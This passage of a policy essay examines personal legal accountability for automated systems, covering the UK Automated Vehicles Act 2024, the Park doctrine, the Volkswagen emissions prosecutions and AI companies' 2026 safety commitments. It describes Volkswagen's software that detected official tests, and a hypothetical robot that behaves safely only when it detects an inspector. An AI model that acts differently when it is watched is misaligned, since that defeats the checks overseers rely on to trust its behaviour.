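Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a company responsible for every self-driving vehicle. The government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in particular places and circumstances, and lists the responsible company in a public register. Ministers can also require that company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government under the scheme.

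If the company gives false or misleading information that is relevant to safety, or withholds information it must provide, the nominated individual commits the same offence. The individual has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence. The company has a similar defence, but a court must ignore it when judging the individual, so the individual could be guilty when the company isn't. A senior manager is also guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

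| Conduct | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|
| Misleading the government in a compulsory interview, or refusing to answer without a reasonable excuse | 2 years |
| Giving false safety information, or withholding it | 5 years |
| The same, if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

The 14-year offence applies to anyone who has committed the five-year one, so its wording seems to cover a nominated individual too.

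The government can order the company to make current or former workers available for interview, even if they have no other connection with the UK. It could therefore question the engineer who chose a braking limit. No authority is known to have done this publicly after the Patriot shootings or the Cruise accident.

All these offences concern information. If the Act covered the delivery robot, a manufacturer that honestly reported its 50-metre limit and the evidence for it would commit none of them, however bad the limit was. The government could respond by refusing or withdrawing the authorisation. This is still better than a system in which nobody outside the company knows about the limit, as in Uber's case.

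Nobody knows yet how well it will work. An official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* from that August marked the main offence as not yet in force. Ministers want the detailed regulations by the second half of 2027, according to the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry group ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*.

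### Convictions without a special regime

Courts can sometimes convict a manager whom nobody nominated as the responsible person. Under the US responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of certain offences without taking part in or knowing about them. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. The FDA told him that inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and two months later they found signs of rodents there again. Park said he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted.

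A jury convicted Park, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. Park was fined $250, but some later defendants have received harsher sentences. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for Austin and Peter DeCoster, whose egg company had caused a salmonella outbreak.

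The doctrine applies only when a statute creates an offence without requiring intent, and most such statutes concern food, drugs, medical devices and pollution. The head of a company selling AI medical devices could therefore be prosecuted if a device violated FDA law. The head of the robot company probably couldn't, because no such statute covers pavement crossings.

Prosecutors in the Volkswagen emissions case used ordinary fraud law. Volkswagen had equipped about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The full pollution controls worked only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

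Several of the people involved received prison sentences:

- James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, received 40 months in a US court in 2017.
- Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had misled US regulators about the emissions, received seven years in the same court that December.
- A German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud in May 2025. It sentenced two of them to prison, one for four and a half years, and gave the others suspended sentences.

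Rupert Stadler, former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023 after admitting that he had let the cars stay on sale. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, who ran the whole group, began in 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health. Who went to prison also depended on where they were. US agents arrested Schmidt at Miami airport as he was leaving after a holiday, while others facing US charges stayed in Germany, which doesn't normally extradite its citizens to the United States.

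The software itself was strong evidence of deceit, because someone had to write code that detected a test, and that code had no honest use that could explain the difference in emissions. Prosecutors also had false statements to regulators and records of employees destroying documents. They didn't have to prove that a particular level of pollution was unreasonable, because the law had set the limit and the company had pretended to meet it.

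The case would be similar if the robot waited for a 6.2-second gap whenever it detected a city inspector and otherwise used the 50-metre limit, because the two rules together would show that somebody knew the difference mattered. An engineer who uses 50 metres everywhere, and tells the city so, has hidden nothing. To convict that engineer after a death, prosecutors would usually have to prove that the choice fell far below what a careful engineer would have done, and expert witnesses could disagree about that. The cases against Cruise and Boeing's chief technical pilot also concerned what they had told regulators, although the jury acquitted the pilot.

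### Does naming a person change anything?

A person who has to approve the whole list can't assume that another team has checked it. The three reviewers voted separately on the camera, the drivers and the kerb, and together approved a crossing that each of them thought unsafe. A single named approver would have had to ask whether the robot should cross at all. Naming someone also gives that person a reason to refuse. An engineer under pressure to loosen a limit can reply that they will have to sign for the change and might be fined for it. After an accident, the city safety board would know whom to question. The Pentagon already specifies which officials must approve an autonomous weapon, although outsiders rarely learn what they approved.

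There is some evidence that personal exposure changes conduct. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws protected part of some bankers' household wealth from creditors. Banks whose managers had married after the laws changed borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This is better evidence than most because the bankers' wedding dates had little to do with how they ran their banks. But the managers stood to lose their own money if the bank failed, a much more direct threat than a regulator's fine.

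Evidence about the British regime is weaker. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But they were answering their own regulator, and the survey covered the whole regime, not the approval of algorithms specifically. The UK government has since concluded from ten years' experience that several of the statutory requirements do not improve conduct further, though it is keeping personal accountability for senior managers.

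Critics worry that a company will nominate a scapegoat. The prosecution of Uber's test driver shows how easily someone with little control can be blamed. Choosing the person before an accident helps, because regulators can insist on someone with authority instead of whoever was closest to the accident. The British vehicle law requires the nominee's consent, but its section on nominations sets no minimum seniority, so a company could pick a junior compliance officer who has no authority to see the test results. The *Park* test handles this better because it starts from the authority the executive actually had.

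Defensive caution is harder to avoid. In the earlier product liability example, removing the robot's unsignalled crossing cost more than it saved once the crossing had tighter conditions. An approver who feared an investigation after any injury, and paid none of the extra delivery costs, would be tempted to remove the crossing anyway. A due-diligence defence reduces this temptation, as long as regulators judge the approver's care and not just the outcome. The approver should also have to explain refusals, since leaving an action off the list can hurt people too. Some extra caution may still be welcome, because the company earns money from a longer list and strangers bear much of the risk.

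Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting mistakes. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Many of the new reports probably described minor events, but organisations often learn about a problem from such events before anyone is hurt.

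Britain plans to separate learning from punishment for self-driving vehicles. A UK government policy paper describes inspectors who will investigate incidents without assigning blame, while other officials impose sanctions. The separation is incomplete because, although prosecutors generally can't use a person's answers in a compulsory interview against them, the *Automated Vehicles Act* makes an exception for the offences of giving false safety information or withholding it. A nominated individual who admits in such an interview that the company hid a failed test may therefore be giving prosecutors evidence to use against them. Without the exception, though, someone who had concealed a danger could admit it in an interview and prosecutors couldn't use the admission against them.

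On balance, naming an approver seems like a good idea if that person can see the evidence and block the release, and if the law punishes concealment or carelessness rather than every bad result. An approver without those powers mainly gives the company someone to blame.

### What AI companies have promised

The main US commitments apply to companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two weeks later, the administration's AI task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

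The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced these:

| What each company should have | By when |
|---|---|
| Its own staff checking how safe its models are | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A published plan, with dates, for technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic internal standards that those controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
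| A compliance review by independent board members, which is only an aim | End of January 2027 |

The controls are supposed to stop models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A permitted-action list has a similar purpose. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

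None of the five commitments requires a particular person to approve a system's permissions or certify that its controls work. The board committee comes closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could question whoever runs the safety team and recommend consequences. But it would still be part of the company whose compliance it reviews, and it may not see individual entries.

Some companies have gone further voluntarily. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decides with the chief executive whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. This gives an identifiable person a real duty, but the company can change that duty, and no regulator can fine the officer for neglecting it. A California law passed in 2025 bans developers of the most advanced models from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its penalties of up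 to $1 million per violation fall on the company, and unlike Britain's vehicle law, it doesn't make individuals personally liable.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes using that vehicle law as a model for software agents, with developers more liable as agents become more autonomous. Its five levels divide responsibility between developers and users, but not among the people inside a company.

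The FCA's rule would be easier to adapt to permitted-action lists because it covers each amendment. Under a similar rule, named people at Anthropic would have had to approve the blocking rules in Claude Code's auto mode and the decision to make that mode the default. A company that bought an agent would need its own approver for how it combined the agent with other tools. At PocketOS the approver would probably have been the founder, Jer Crane, who didn't know what his token allowed.
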